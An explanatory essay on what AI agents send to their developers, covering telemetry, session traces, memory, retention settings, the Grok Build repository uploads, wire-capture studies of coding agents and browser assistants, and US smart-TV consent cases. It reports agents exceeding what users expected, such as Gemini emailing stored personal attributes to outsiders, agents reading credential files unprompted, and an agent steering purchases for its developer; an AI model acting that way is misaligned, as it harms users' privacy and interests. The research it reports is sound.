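# What AI agents report to their developers, and whether they can stay loyal to their users

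## What an AI agent sends to its developer, and who wants it

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user by reading data, calling tools and taking actions. It runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent's user gives it a goal and leaves the steps to the software. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others have built agents into browsers and apps, where people use them to write software, shop, sort mail and book travel.

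The model behind such an agent usually runs on computers controlled by its developer, the company that builds the agent or its model. Small models can run entirely on a user's own machine, but the best-known products don't work that way. Sometimes another business, the deployer, offers the agent to its own customers or staff. Either way, the agent has to send out the material it works on to do its job, so the developer receives things the user might show to nobody else, and it has its own reasons to want them.

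### One request and the data it produces

Suppose a user's employer offers three health insurance plans for next year. She has a ChatGPT Plus subscription. In the desktop app she picks Work, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes as an agent for longer, multi-step jobs. She connects her Gmail account, opens her folder of medical bills, and asks which plan would have cost her the least this year.

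The app bundles her request with instructions the developer wrote in advance and a list of tools the model may call, and sends the bundle to the model. The model first returns a tool call, such as a search of her mailbox for "open enrollment". The app runs the search, adds the results to the bundle and sends it again. Next the model requests a bill, and the app sends that too. This continues until the model has enough information to write a comparison. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. InfoQ (2026) reports that when the bundle passes a set length, Codex calls a special service, which returns a shorter version to replace the earlier conversation.

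Everything in the bundle is model traffic, meaning the prompts, files and tool results that an agent must send to a remote model to do the task. Agents that run on the user's machine send it too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs locally but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. OpenAI warns that task context in Work "may be stored in the cloud, even when work runs locally". So a bill that she never uploaded leaves her laptop when the agent reads it, as does anything else the search turns up, such as a reminder from a fertility clinic or her brother's email about his biopsy, which happens to contain the word "deductible". *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a newsletter essay about coding agents, describes a similar hypothetical accident, in which someone starts Claude Code in a documents folder to build a note-taking app and forgets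 that one of the notes holds a medical record.

The app also sends telemetry, which is data about its use or surroundings beyond what the task requires. For AI coding tools, *telemetry* (Pozo Ramos, 2026) lists crash reports, session counts, token totals and tool invocations. In the insurance session, the telemetry might record fourteen minutes of use, thirty-one tool calls and one crash on a scanned PDF. Anthropic says Claude Code's telemetry covers latency, reliability and usage patterns but not code or file paths, and users can turn it off separately from error reports.

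If the documentation is right, telemetry is the less sensitive part of the data. Switching it off stops the crash report but doesn't change what happens to the user's bills. The line between telemetry and more sensitive data is sometimes unclear, though. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a safety blocklist. It sends only the hostname, but that can be revealing if the site belongs to a fertility clinic.

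A session trace is a stored record of a whole session, including prompts, tool calls, results and sometimes files. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists data for its assistant Gemini that includes "model thinking steps", screen captures and cookies containing website login information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* covers an older product, which Work has since replaced. That product kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them.

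Traces are valuable because they show what worked. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* makes this argument for programming, where a trace holds the request, the relevant files, the code and the test results. An insurance comparison has no tests, but if the user writes back that the agent missed her February surgery, and the agent fixes the total, the trace contains a mistake and its correction, which is useful training material.

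Last, the agent may save facts for later sessions, such as that the user takes insulin or is worried about money. This is long-term memory, and the memory page where users can check it is probably incomplete. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented people with up to 83 personal attributes and had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They then compared each product's memory page with what the agent revealed when asked specific questions. After ordinary conversations, the agents revealed more than their pages showed, by an average of 21 percentage points. The gap was 35 points for Copilot and zero for Claude, but the study used only two invented people, so the ranking of products may not mean much.

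### Transmission, retention, use and disclosure

Privacy settings often treat four separate events as one. Transmission is the data leaving the user's laptop or mailbox for the developer's servers. Retention is the developer keeping a copy after the agent has answered. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that ordinary chats stay until the user deletes them. Use is what the developer does with the copy, such as training a model on it or checking it for fraud. Disclosure is the data reaching someone else, such as a court or another app. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that a connected app may receive relevant conversation content, memories, an IP address and an approximate location.

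A setting that stops one of these may not stop the others. She could try the following steps, which are based on the companies' own documents, including OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026).

| What she does | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT | Training on her new conversations | The app still sends the bills. OpenAI still keeps the chat, can monitor it for misuse and may disclose it. |
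| Disconnects Gmail from ChatGPT | New reading of her mailbox through that connection | OpenAI does not automatically delete existing chats or saved memories. |
| Deletes the chat | Retention of that chat, normally within 30 days | Separately saved files stay with OpenAI, and outside apps keep what they already have. |
| Turns off "Keep activity" in Gemini | Training on future chats, unless she sends feedback | Google still receives the chats, stores them for 72 hours and may have people review them for safety. |

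Even the middle column relies largely on the companies' own claims. When Jarin and colleagues deleted everything the products let them delete, all five agents still revealed something about the invented people. Averaged over the tests, ChatGPT revealed 17.8% of what the researchers asked about and Claude 2.1%. OpenAI's 30-day deletion window may account for some of what ChatGPT revealed, but that is little help to a user who thinks her data is already gone.

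Zero data retention is a promise not to store prompts and outputs after processing a request, but the developer still receives them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) offers this to eligible API customers, who connect their own software to the models, though automated safety checks still run on what they send. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes its consumer plans, so a person with an ordinary subscription, like the user here, doesn't get it. Some data can be kept even for customers who have it. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic may hold flagged sessions for up to two years and requires retention by default for its Fable models.

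Some settings control two things at once. If a consumer lets Anthropic train on her Claude Code sessions, Anthropic also keeps them for five years instead of 30 days. Gemini can reach Gmail only while "Keep activity" is on, and that setting also lets Google train on the saved activity. If our user turned it off to keep her medical bills out of training, she would lose the mailbox search that the task depends on.

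OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from a connected Google app, even with "Improve the model for everyone" switched on. One of the exceptions is anything that appears in ChatGPT's response. So unless she has turned that setting off, OpenAI may train on the paragraph in which the agent quotes the insurer's email, though not on the email itself.

An agent can also disclose user data without anyone at the company deciding that it should. In a proof of concept on one product, Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails while it had access to stored memories. Across the trials, 71% of the stored attributes appeared at least once in a message to an outside recipient, even though the conversations had not supplied them. They included a home address, an immigration status and a miscarriage. Turning off training would not prevent this kind of leak.

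### Five purposes for the same record

Developers and others want this data for five purposes, and a single OpenAI policy covers all of them. The most obvious is running the service. For example, an agent has to read a user's bills to compare them, and the user pays OpenAI a subscription to get that answer.

Improving products and training models benefits the developer most directly. A user who contributes data may get a better agent next year, but so will users who contributed none. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* raises the possibility that people's traces help train their own replacements, with no compensation beyond cheap access.

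Advertising benefits the developer and the advertiser, and perhaps users who would rather see ads than pay. An insurer would presumably pay well to know who is comparing health plans in November. OpenAI currently personalizes ads for people on its Free and Go plans, but not for Plus subscribers. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users if that changes. Either company could change its policy.

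Safety monitoring means examining use of a model to find serious misuse or dangerous behavior by the model itself. It mostly protects other people, and it spares the developer a scandal. It can also protect the user. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop, and argues that some serious risks show up only across several interactions. But the monitoring is broad. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms", which includes the biopsy email.

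Finally, governments ask for records to investigate crimes or enforce other laws. This may benefit the public, but the person in the records often has reason to object. OpenAI allows itself to share data when the law requires it or when the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law.

The five are hard to separate because a single session trace can serve them all. The agent needs it for perhaps an hour to finish the comparison. A training team has reason to keep it for years, and a safety team has reason to link it with her other sessions. An advertising system needs only one line from it (comparing health plans, high medical spending). A government can demand any of it that still exists. Written policies can at least separate some of these uses. For API customers, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and does not train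 on the data unless the customer opts in.

### An agent with two masters

An agent has divided loyalty when it acts for the user under instructions and incentives that someone else has set. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give a shopping example. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the user's instruction, but the user never learns that the cheaper offer existed. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, a legal duty to put the other person's interest first.

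The same thing could happen in the insurance session if one of the three insurers pays for referrals. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that the danger arises when the user doesn't know the assistant's incentives, since it could then favor an advertiser without her noticing. Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon's shopping agent as their main example. They show that Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers and their data inside the app and doesn't disclose how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others, but they don't show that the agent steers or cheats anyone.

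Loyalty applies to the data an agent collects as well as to what it recommends. An agent that opens forty emails when six would do may just be thorough, but it also leaves its developer with a more detailed record, and the user can't tell whether that was the reason.

Older products raised milder versions of this. A smart TV can report what is on its screen, and a chatbot receives mainly what people type or upload. An agent also reads material the user never chose to enter, including other people's letters to her, and combines data from accounts that used to be separate. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with such access can infer illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. This broad access is also the reason to use an agent. Telling it to read less makes it less useful, since a comparison of health plans is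 worth little if it ignores the user's bills. A user can turn off a television's telemetry and keep watching, but an agent that relies on a remote model stops working when its traffic to the model is blocked.

That moves the argument from whether data leaves the laptop to what happens to it afterwards. Researchers can intercept a program's traffic, as they did with the coding agent Grok Build, but this doesn't show them what happens once the data reaches the developer. Can a developer keep the five purposes separate, so that data it receives to run a task or catch misuse isn't also used for advertising or a political investigation, and could an outsider tell if it failed?

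## What agents have been measured sending

In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding agent, was uploading entire projects to its developer, including files the agent had never opened. Two broader studies from 2025 examined seven coding agents and ten browser assistants. All three investigations used wire capture, which intercepts and decrypts a program's network traffic. This is the most direct way for an outsider to check what an agent transmits, because people can do it on their own computers without the developer's help.

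### How wire capture works

Agents encrypt their traffic, so someone watching the network can see which server an agent contacts and roughly how much data passes, but can't read the data. To read it, a tester routes the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet. The agent makes an encrypted connection to the proxy, which decrypts the data, saves a copy, and sends the data on to the developer's server over a second encrypted connection.

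Normally the agent would refuse to connect, because the proxy isn't the server it is trying to reach. Servers prove their identity with certificates, which a computer accepts if they are signed by an authority on its trusted list. So the tester creates a new authority and adds it to the list, which lets the proxy present an acceptable certificate for any site. This doesn't work on programs that accept only particular certificates, a defense known as pinning. Grok Build did not use pinning against the proxy.

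The tester also has to work out which file a piece of traffic came from. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, cereblab (2026) planted a unique string in each file of a throwaway project. The fake database password, for instance, was CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS. If that string appears in a recorded request, the password file has left the machine, and a reply with status code 200 means the server accepted the request. A missing string is weaker evidence that a file stayed on the machine, since a program may compress or encode the file before sending it.

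Measurements can miss some of the data an agent sends. cereblab at first concluded that Grok Build's large uploads were failing, because a tool that counted the data sent by one process showed less than a megabyte. That method misses uploads by a separate process, and cereblab withdrew the claim after capturing the actual traffic. In *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye, of the security firm Chaser Systems, found that parts of some agents ignored the computer's proxy settings. Pye therefore ran each agent in a sandbox whose only route to the internet was through the proxy.

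### The Grok Build uploads

Grok Build runs in a terminal and works on the files in a programmer's project. Its developer, xAI, is now part of SpaceX and has also been called SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. cereblab tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer account and found that it sent data off the machine through two channels.

The first carried the model traffic. When Grok Build read a file of fake passwords, it sent the contents to xAI word for word. This was partly to be expected, although a more careful product might have blanked out the passwords first. Grok Build may have a filter for real keys that missed these because they didn't look much like real ones. In a control run, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and read nothing, and the marker from an unopened file did not appear in the model traffic.

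The second channel sent data to storage. To test how much it would carry, cereblab created a repository (a project folder with its saved change history) containing about 12 GB of random data. Grok Build sent 73 chunks of roughly 75 MB each, or 5.10 GiB in all, before cereblab stopped recording, and the server accepted every one. Model traffic in the same session came to 192 KB. The uploads continued even after the free account hit its usage limit and xAI's server began refusing requests to the model, so they can't have been needed to produce an answer.

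Several news reports repeated the ratio between the two channels, about 27,800 to one. That ratio depends on the size of the repository, and cereblab had chosen a very large one. The ratio would have been far smaller with a 12 MB project. The figure does show that the upload didn't depend on what the model had read, because 192 KB of traffic can't contain five gigabytes of random files.

A much smaller test by cereblab is more convincing. cereblab took a real project, put a marker in a file called never_read_canary.txt, and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. The agent uploaded a git bundle of about 152 KB, a single file containing a repository and its history. cereblab extracted the bundle from the recorded traffic and unpacked it with ordinary programming tools. It contained the unopened file with its marker, the other 46 files, and all four saved versions of the project.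 Repeating the test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

Sending a project's history may be worse than sending its current files, because the history keeps any passwords that programmers saved by mistake and later deleted. The Hacker News therefore advised users to replace any password that had ever been in a repository they opened with the tool, including deleted ones.

cereblab ran the small test with "Improve the model" switched off. This is the account setting that a worried user would probably try first, and it made no difference to the upload. The server's settings message to the program still included an instruction to upload traces. The destination was a Google Cloud storage area named grok-code-session-traces, so these were session traces in the sense used earlier, but with the whole project attached.

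Other users' reports suggest that some uploads were larger still. A commenter on cereblab's page, wetlink, had the same version of the program and found 339 queued uploads from four projects in its log. In one session the "project" was wetlink's entire home directory. The queued uploads may never have been sent. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes another user who ran the tool in a home directory and described seeing it upload SSH keys, a password manager database, documents and photos. If that account is right, the uploads weren't limited to files in a repository. Neither report is backed by the kind of evidence cereblab published.

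cereblab was careful about what the test left open. It did not show that xAI trained models on the code, and The Hacker News notes that it did not show employees reading it either. cereblab never saw a full 12 GB upload finish. The logs from three runs on smaller repositories no longer exist, and nobody checked every kind of account. cereblab found no mention of the uploads in the installation script or the quickstart guide, but did not search all of xAI's documentation.

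xAI marketed Grok Build with a claim that it transmitted nothing from a user's codebase during a session, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*. That claim could hardly have been true even without the repository uploads, because the agent's model runs on xAI's servers.

### How xAI responded

The uploads stopped on July 13. In six more tests of the same version, cereblab saw none. The program on the laptop hadn't changed, but xAI's server was now sending it a different setting, `disable_codebase_upload: true`. Another developer, Peter Dedene, reported the same setting on his account. The Hacker News reported that a later build, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code, so at that point xAI could have restarted the uploads by changing the setting, without anyone installing an update.

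A wire capture's result therefore holds only for one version of a program, on one account, under the settings the server sent that day. A company that wanted to mislead testers could in principle turn off an upload for them and leave it on for everyone else. There is no sign that xAI did this, and Dedene's report is some evidence against it.

xAI made its case on X. It stated that business customers with zero data retention had never had code or traces stored, which cereblab's tests on consumer accounts can neither confirm nor refute. It told other users that they could run a command, /privacy, to turn off retention and delete data already uploaded. cereblab tested the command and found that it governed what xAI kept and didn't block what the program sent. That matches xAI's description, but a user who typed "/privacy" hoping to keep code on the laptop would have been disappointed.

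The company later admitted that during the early beta it had retained data by default for users without zero data retention. It also said it had respected users' choice to disable data uploads. That statement may refer to a different setting from "Improve the model", which cereblab had switched off, so it doesn't necessarily contradict cereblab's test. CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* interprets it as referring to users who disabled uploads in the program itself. They could do this with a line in a configuration file, which wetlink found blocked the codebase upload even when other settings would have forced it on. So xAI's claim may well be true, but it is a weak defense, since few people would look for a setting to stop an upload they didn't know about.

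On the reason for the uploads, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote that retaining some data helps with debugging. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, replies that a project's history and password files are no use for debugging, and that the history would be more useful for training a model. Yet the same article ends with a guess that a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier. Debugging seems to me a plausible reason to keep traces, but a less plausible one to keep every past version of a project. The traffic is consistent with either debugging or training as the motive.

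Musk also promised that all user data uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". In a July 14 update, cereblab wrote that the deletion had not yet been confirmed as complete. CyberInsider listed what xAI had still not disclosed, including how many people the uploads affected, how long it had stored their data and whether it would notify them.

On July 15 xAI published the program's source code under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets others inspect, change and reuse it. Willison counted 844,530 lines and found remnants of the upload code, apparently disabled, including a function for uploading session data that now only returned an error. The release had no development history, so readers couldn't see when the upload code was added or who had approved it. Outsiders can now look for upload code before it runs, and xAI says people can run the tool with a model on their own hardware,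 in which case the model traffic need not go to xAI. They still can't tell from the published code what xAI did with the projects it had already received.

### The November leak

In November, Dent (2026) reported for Engadget, in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, that a flaw in Grok Build had exposed data from thousands of users and from the company itself. This leak is easy to confuse with the repository uploads because xAI also uses the name Grok Build for a service that builds a small app from a description and publishes it at an address ending in grok.me (xAI, *Grok Build on web and mobile*, 2026). The November leak involved those published apps and was unrelated to the repository uploads.

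A security firm, Claroc, found 37,571 Grok-built apps online and could open 35,578 of them (94.7%) without signing in (Popular AI, 2026, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*). Most were games, calculators or landing pages, presumably meant for the public. Claroc estimated that between 650 and 800 held private data. That data included a roster of more than 3,500 hospital employees and a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care. Staff at xAI and its sister company X had made 24 of the open apps, including a sales map covering 594 accounts.

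The main cause seems to have been a default sharing setting. In the paid account that Claroc tested, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected. xAI said the default on its own staff accounts was "Only you". It also replied that apps stay private until their creators publish them, and Claroc agreed. The links looked random enough to be secret, but looking up a web address leaves records that others can search, and Claroc found the apps that way.

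This case involved disclosure to strangers, rather than the transmission and retention at issue in the July case. Capturing network traffic would not have revealed the disclosure, because the apps' creators had sent their data to xAI on purpose.

### Seven coding agents in 2025

Judging from the available comparisons, Grok Build seems to have been unusual. The Hacker News reports that cereblab ran similar tests on other tools and saw no repository upload from Claude Code or Codex. Gemini uploaded no repository while idle, but a usage limit cut short its test on a realistic task.

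Pye's study, conducted between July and September 2025, gives a fuller picture of ordinary behavior across Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Junie, Zed, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Chaser Systems sells a firewall that can block such traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the report describes its methods in detail and finds some of the products fairly restrained in what they send.

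Pye gave each agent the same project, a small Flappy Bird game written in Python. He asked it to explore the project, add a leaderboard backed by a database, save its work to GitHub and upload a test report to a public website. In the last prompts, he asked it to look up an Amazon cloud account and list the contents of a credentials file outside the project. Where the product allowed it, Pye ran the test three times: with telemetry off, with it on, and with it on but the telemetry servers blocked.

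| Agent and version | Telemetry on | Telemetry off | Telemetry servers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI 0.9.0 | No separate telemetry; a session ID and version number traveled with the model traffic | Pye found no setting | No separate server to block |
| Gemini CLI 0.1.21 | 8 requests, each with a list of events | None noted | Worked normally, but made over 100 extra attempts to send telemetry |
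| Claude Code 1.0.85 | Almost 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB in total | None noted | Worked normally, with many more empty requests to Anthropic's main server |
| Junie 252.284.66 | 6 requests, several over 20 KB | None noted | Worked normally |
| Zed 0.201.6 | About 5 requests | One request if the user opted out during setup | Worked normally |
| Copilot in VS Code 1.103.1 | More than 250 requests to four servers | Still contacted three telemetry servers | Worked normally and sent fewer requests |
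| Cursor 1.5.9 | Many kinds of report, mostly to the servers that also ran the service | Pye found no setting; Privacy Mode made no visible difference | Not tested |

The number of requests an agent sends is a poor guide to how much its developer learns. Of the three terminal agents, Claude Code sent the most requests and Codex CLI the fewest. But Gemini CLI sent its events in batches, while Claude Code usually sent each event separately, with identifiers and technical details attached. This difference explains some of the gap between eight requests and a thousand, but not all of it, because Claude Code also recorded more types of event than the other products.

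When Pye blocked Gemini CLI's telemetry server, the program tried to send about 150 times as much telemetry as before, almost twice the volume of its model traffic. Pye guessed that it was retrying after each failure. The proxy stopped all of this data from leaving the machine.

All five agents that Pye tested with their telemetry servers blocked kept working. This supports the distinction between telemetry and model traffic, since a product that runs normally without telemetry doesn't need it for the task. Telemetry can still help developers, who can't fix crashes they don't know about, and that is a reason to ask users for the data.

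Opting out didn't always work. Copilot still made six requests to two of its telemetry servers when its telemetry level was set to "off". The requests had no content, but their headers included an identifier for the installation. Requests to a third server seemed unaffected by the setting. Zed had a smaller lapse, sending a single message before a new user had finished setting it up.

The model traffic revealed more than the telemetry for every agent whose prompts Pye could read clearly. Requests grew during each session as the agent resent more of the conversation. Zed's started at about 50 KB and ended above 200 KB, and most of Claude Code's were between 200 and 300 KB. A file the agent opened in the first minute might therefore go to the developer dozens of times. Codex CLI repeated less, and its total traffic was under a third of what Junie or Gemini CLI sent. These volumes are only roughly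 comparable because the agents ran different models and took different steps.

Codex looks less cautious in the credentials test than in its telemetry. It read the file of Amazon credentials without confirmation, while running in a mode that lets it act without asking for most approvals. Zed also read the file without confirmation, but warned that the credentials were now in the chat. Claude Code usually read it after one confirmation, and Gemini CLI and Copilot refused. For someone worried about secrets leaving their laptop, whether an agent reads such a file matters much more than how many messages it sends about response times.

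Cursor was the hardest to assess because it encoded its data and used the same few servers for nearly everything. Pye saw it upload whole project files, and later changes to them, whether Privacy Mode was on or off. Gergely presents Cursor as the considerate alternative to Grok Build, writing that it indexes code on the user's machine, sends only a numerical representation of it, and does not store the code on its server. The claims about local indexing and sending only a numerical representation are hard to reconcile with Pye's capture, at least for the 2025 version. Cursor may receive files without storing them, but this can't be confirmed from the traffic.

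These results are for versions from the summer of 2025, and some will be out of date. Claude Code still has the separate switches for telemetry and error reports that Pye found, according to Anthropic's documentation. Defaults can also change to collect more data. In April 2026, GitHub turned telemetry on by default in its command-line tool, which coding agents can run for users but which isn't itself an agent. During Pye's tests, Anthropic also changed its policy so that consumers had to opt out if they didn't want their data used for training.

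### Ten browser assistants

Coding agents mostly see code, while an assistant in a web browser can see whatever its user looks at, including bank statements and test results. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested the ten most popular AI-assistant browser extensions, including Merlin, Sider, Monica, TinaMind, Harpa, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot and Perplexity. (Perplexity's extension is separate from Comet, its browser with a built-in agent, which has since become the subject of a lawsuit.) The extensions mainly answered questions and summarized pages, though some could also fill in forms or carry out tasks.

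Nine of the ten generated their answers on remote servers. Some started without the user asking, for instance when she typed a query into a search engine. They sent anywhere from part of the page she was viewing to all of its underlying content.

Vekaria and colleagues tested the assistants on private pages as well as public ones. Merlin collected the most, including what users typed into forms. It sent its servers medical records from a university health portal, a student's academic records and a Social Security number entered on a US tax website. An assistant may well need the text of a tax form to explain it, but it is much harder to see why it would need the user's Social Security number.

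Some of the data also went to a third party, Google. Sider and Merlin sent identifiers for the user and the chat to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites and apps. TinaMind sent identifiers to another Google analytics address. Merlin also sent the user's question, which Vekaria and colleagues warn could let Google track the user and target ads at her across its services. They observed the transfer but did not see Google use the data this way.

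Network traffic doesn't show what a company has concluded about a user, so the researchers tested for profiling separately. They exposed each assistant to clues about a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then asked questions it would answer differently if it had inferred these correctly. ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider showed signs of profiling on all five, even after the user moved to a different browsing context. Harpa personalized its answers only within the same context. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling.

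Someone who has been reading about apartments in Leeds may be glad of a personalized answer that recommends a dentist there instead of in London. But such an answer means the assistant has kept something about her and applied it to a question she thought was unrelated. Profiling is also a separate problem from sending data to third parties. TinaMind sent identifiers to an analytics service but showed little sign of profiling, so a user who judged it only by its answers would have missed the transfer.

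### When a setting leaves the traffic unchanged

Several privacy settings in these tests had no effect on what the agents sent. Grok Build uploaded the project whether "Improve the model" was on or off. Codex CLI's traffic stayed the same when Pye opted in to letting OpenAI train on prompts and code. Cursor sent project files in both of its modes.

A training setting governs how the developer uses data, not whether the agent sends it, so a tester should see the same traffic whether the developer obeys the setting or ignores it. Identical traffic therefore doesn't show that the settings did nothing. cereblab could detect Grok Build sending files that the task didn't require, and Pye could detect Copilot contacting telemetry servers after an opt-out, because both tests were about what the agent sends.

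The profiling test reveals a little more, since it and the memory test by Jarin and colleagues can both detect data that affects an assistant's answers. But if a developer uses a session to decide which features to copy from a competitor, or gives it to an investigator, the user's next answer will probably look no different. Deleting the data would probably not show in the answers either. Axios pointed out in *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) that it was unclear how xAI's customers could check for themselves that their code was gone.

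## Consent in the smart TV and connected car cases

Smart TVs and connected cars sent data about their owners to manufacturers for years before AI agents existed. The manufacturers could point to terms that owners had accepted or settings they could have changed. US enforcers have been challenging this kind of consent since 2017, and they have set out fairly precisely what a company should do before it treats a customer as having agreed.

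### What counts as consent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, defined consent in detail in January 2026, in a case against General Motors (GM). Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, GM must first tell a driver what kinds of data it will collect, why, who else will receive the data and how to withdraw consent. This notice must be hard to miss and separate from the privacy policy and terms of use. GM may start collecting the data only after the driver does something that clearly shows agreement. Closing a pop-up doesn't count as agreement, and neither does a click on a screen that has the effect of undermining the driver's choice, whatever its designers intended.

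The FTC calls this "affirmative express consent". Before collecting data, a company must give users a clear notice separate from its general terms, state how it will use the data, and have users agree through an affirmative act.

The legal basis for these cases is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which broadly bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and has no specific rule about consent to data collection. A practice is deceptive if a company misstates or leaves out a fact that would matter to consumers. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Consent matters to the unfairness test because people can't reasonably avoid a practice they don't know about.

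A company can avoid deceiving people by disclosing what it does. The ban on unfair practices can apply to a company that never said anything false, but the FTC then has to identify an injury, which is harder when the company took only information.

### Vizio and the fingerprinted screen

Automatic content recognition (ACR) is software that identifies what a television is showing. National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) compares it to Shazam, the app that names a song from a few seconds of sound.

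Vizio, a large TV maker, began using automatic content recognition (ACR) in 2014. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017), each TV captured a selection of pixels from the screen, second by second, and sent information about them to Vizio's servers. The servers compared this information with a database of films, programs and commercials to identify what the household was watching, when and for how long. Because the software read the screen, it also captured what people watched through cable boxes, DVD players and antennas. Vizio said it captured up to 100 billion data points a day from more than 10 million TVs.

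A system like this can only identify what is in its database. A family video should match nothing, but the TV's maker might still learn something from it if the TV sends enough of the picture.

Vizio put ACR on new TVs and installed it remotely on sets that people had already bought. Owners of the older sets saw a message that "Smart Interactivity has been enabled on your TV", which disappeared after a minute and didn't mention viewing data. People who bought new sets from August 2014 saw no on-screen notice. The settings menu described Smart Interactivity as a way to get program offers and suggestions, but Vizio had provided none on most TVs for more than two years.

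Vizio licensed the viewing histories to other companies, which used them to measure audiences, check whether ads worked and, from March 2016, target ads at viewers on their other devices. It also gave IP addresses to a data company that could add a household's income, education and marital status. However, Vizio's contracts barred the companies that licensed the histories from identifying viewers by name.

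The FTC and New Jersey filed their suit in February 2017 together with a settlement, in which Vizio neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million, or 20 cents for each of the 11 million TVs involved, and to delete most of the viewing data it had collected before March 2016. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2017) requires Vizio to get consent before collecting any viewing data, and again if it materially changes what it collects or shares.

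Ohlhausen (2017), in *Concurring Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, agreed with the FTC that Vizio had deceived people, since consumers don't expect a TV to report what they watch and might have chosen a different one had they known. But she was less sure that sharing viewing histories caused "substantial injury", and noted that the FTC can't call a practice unfair mainly on public policy grounds.

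Her doubt is less persuasive when the data is more revealing. In a 2024 statement on the FTC's case against the data broker Kochava, another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, accepted that exposing people's visits to places linked to medical, religious or political activity was likely to injure them. An agent's record of someone's medical bills seems closer to records of such visits than to a list of television programs.

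### The state suits against TV makers

On December 15, 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL over ACR. He sued under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to The Record's *Texas sues 5 smart TV manufacturers over data collection practices*. SlashGear's *Texas Sues Major Smart TV Companies Over Spying Software Claims* reports that the state accused the companies of turning ACR on by default or using confusing setup screens to steer people into accepting it.

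Paxton's office also said the software could take a screenshot every 500 milliseconds, in a press release quoted in beSpacific's *Texas sues biggest TV makers, alleging smart TVs spy on users*. The TVs may send less than a full screenshot, though. Engadget's *Texas sues five TV manufacturers over predatory ad-targeting spyware* describes ACR as matching short fingerprints to a database, which would reveal a film's name but not necessarily the contents of a private document.

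On January 5, 2026, a court in Collin County temporarily barred Samsung from collecting ACR data from Texans. CyberInsider reports that the court vacated the order the next day, declaring it of "no force or effect whatsoever". The order is therefore weak evidence of how a Texas court would rule after hearing both sides. Digital Policy Alert dates the settlement to February 26. Samsung agreed to stop collecting ACR data from Texans without their express, informed consent, and to add consent screens to its TVs. It maintained that its existing privacy policy had complied with Texas rules and that its TVs "do not spy on consumers".

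LG had also settled by May 11, on terms that look weaker. It agreed to show a pop-up explaining the collection, offer a simple way to opt out, and withhold viewing data from the Chinese Communist Party. Samsung must wait for a viewer to agree before collecting data, while LG can apparently collect it unless the viewer opts out. National Law Review calls the two deals similar, so the difference may be smaller in practice. But under the FTC's definition, a viewer who ignores a pop-up hasn't consented.

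Texas's cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending in May. Sony also faces a proposed class action in California. A federal judge there dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims as inadequately pleaded but let two common law claims continue, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*. Private plaintiffs may therefore struggle where attorneys general have won settlements.

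Nebraska sued TCL on November 25. According to KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026), the state alleges that TCL's software reads the screen even when the TV is only serving as a monitor for a laptop. The state also alleges that a TV without an internet connection stores what it captures and sends it when it reconnects. If so, taking the TV offline would only delay the transmission.

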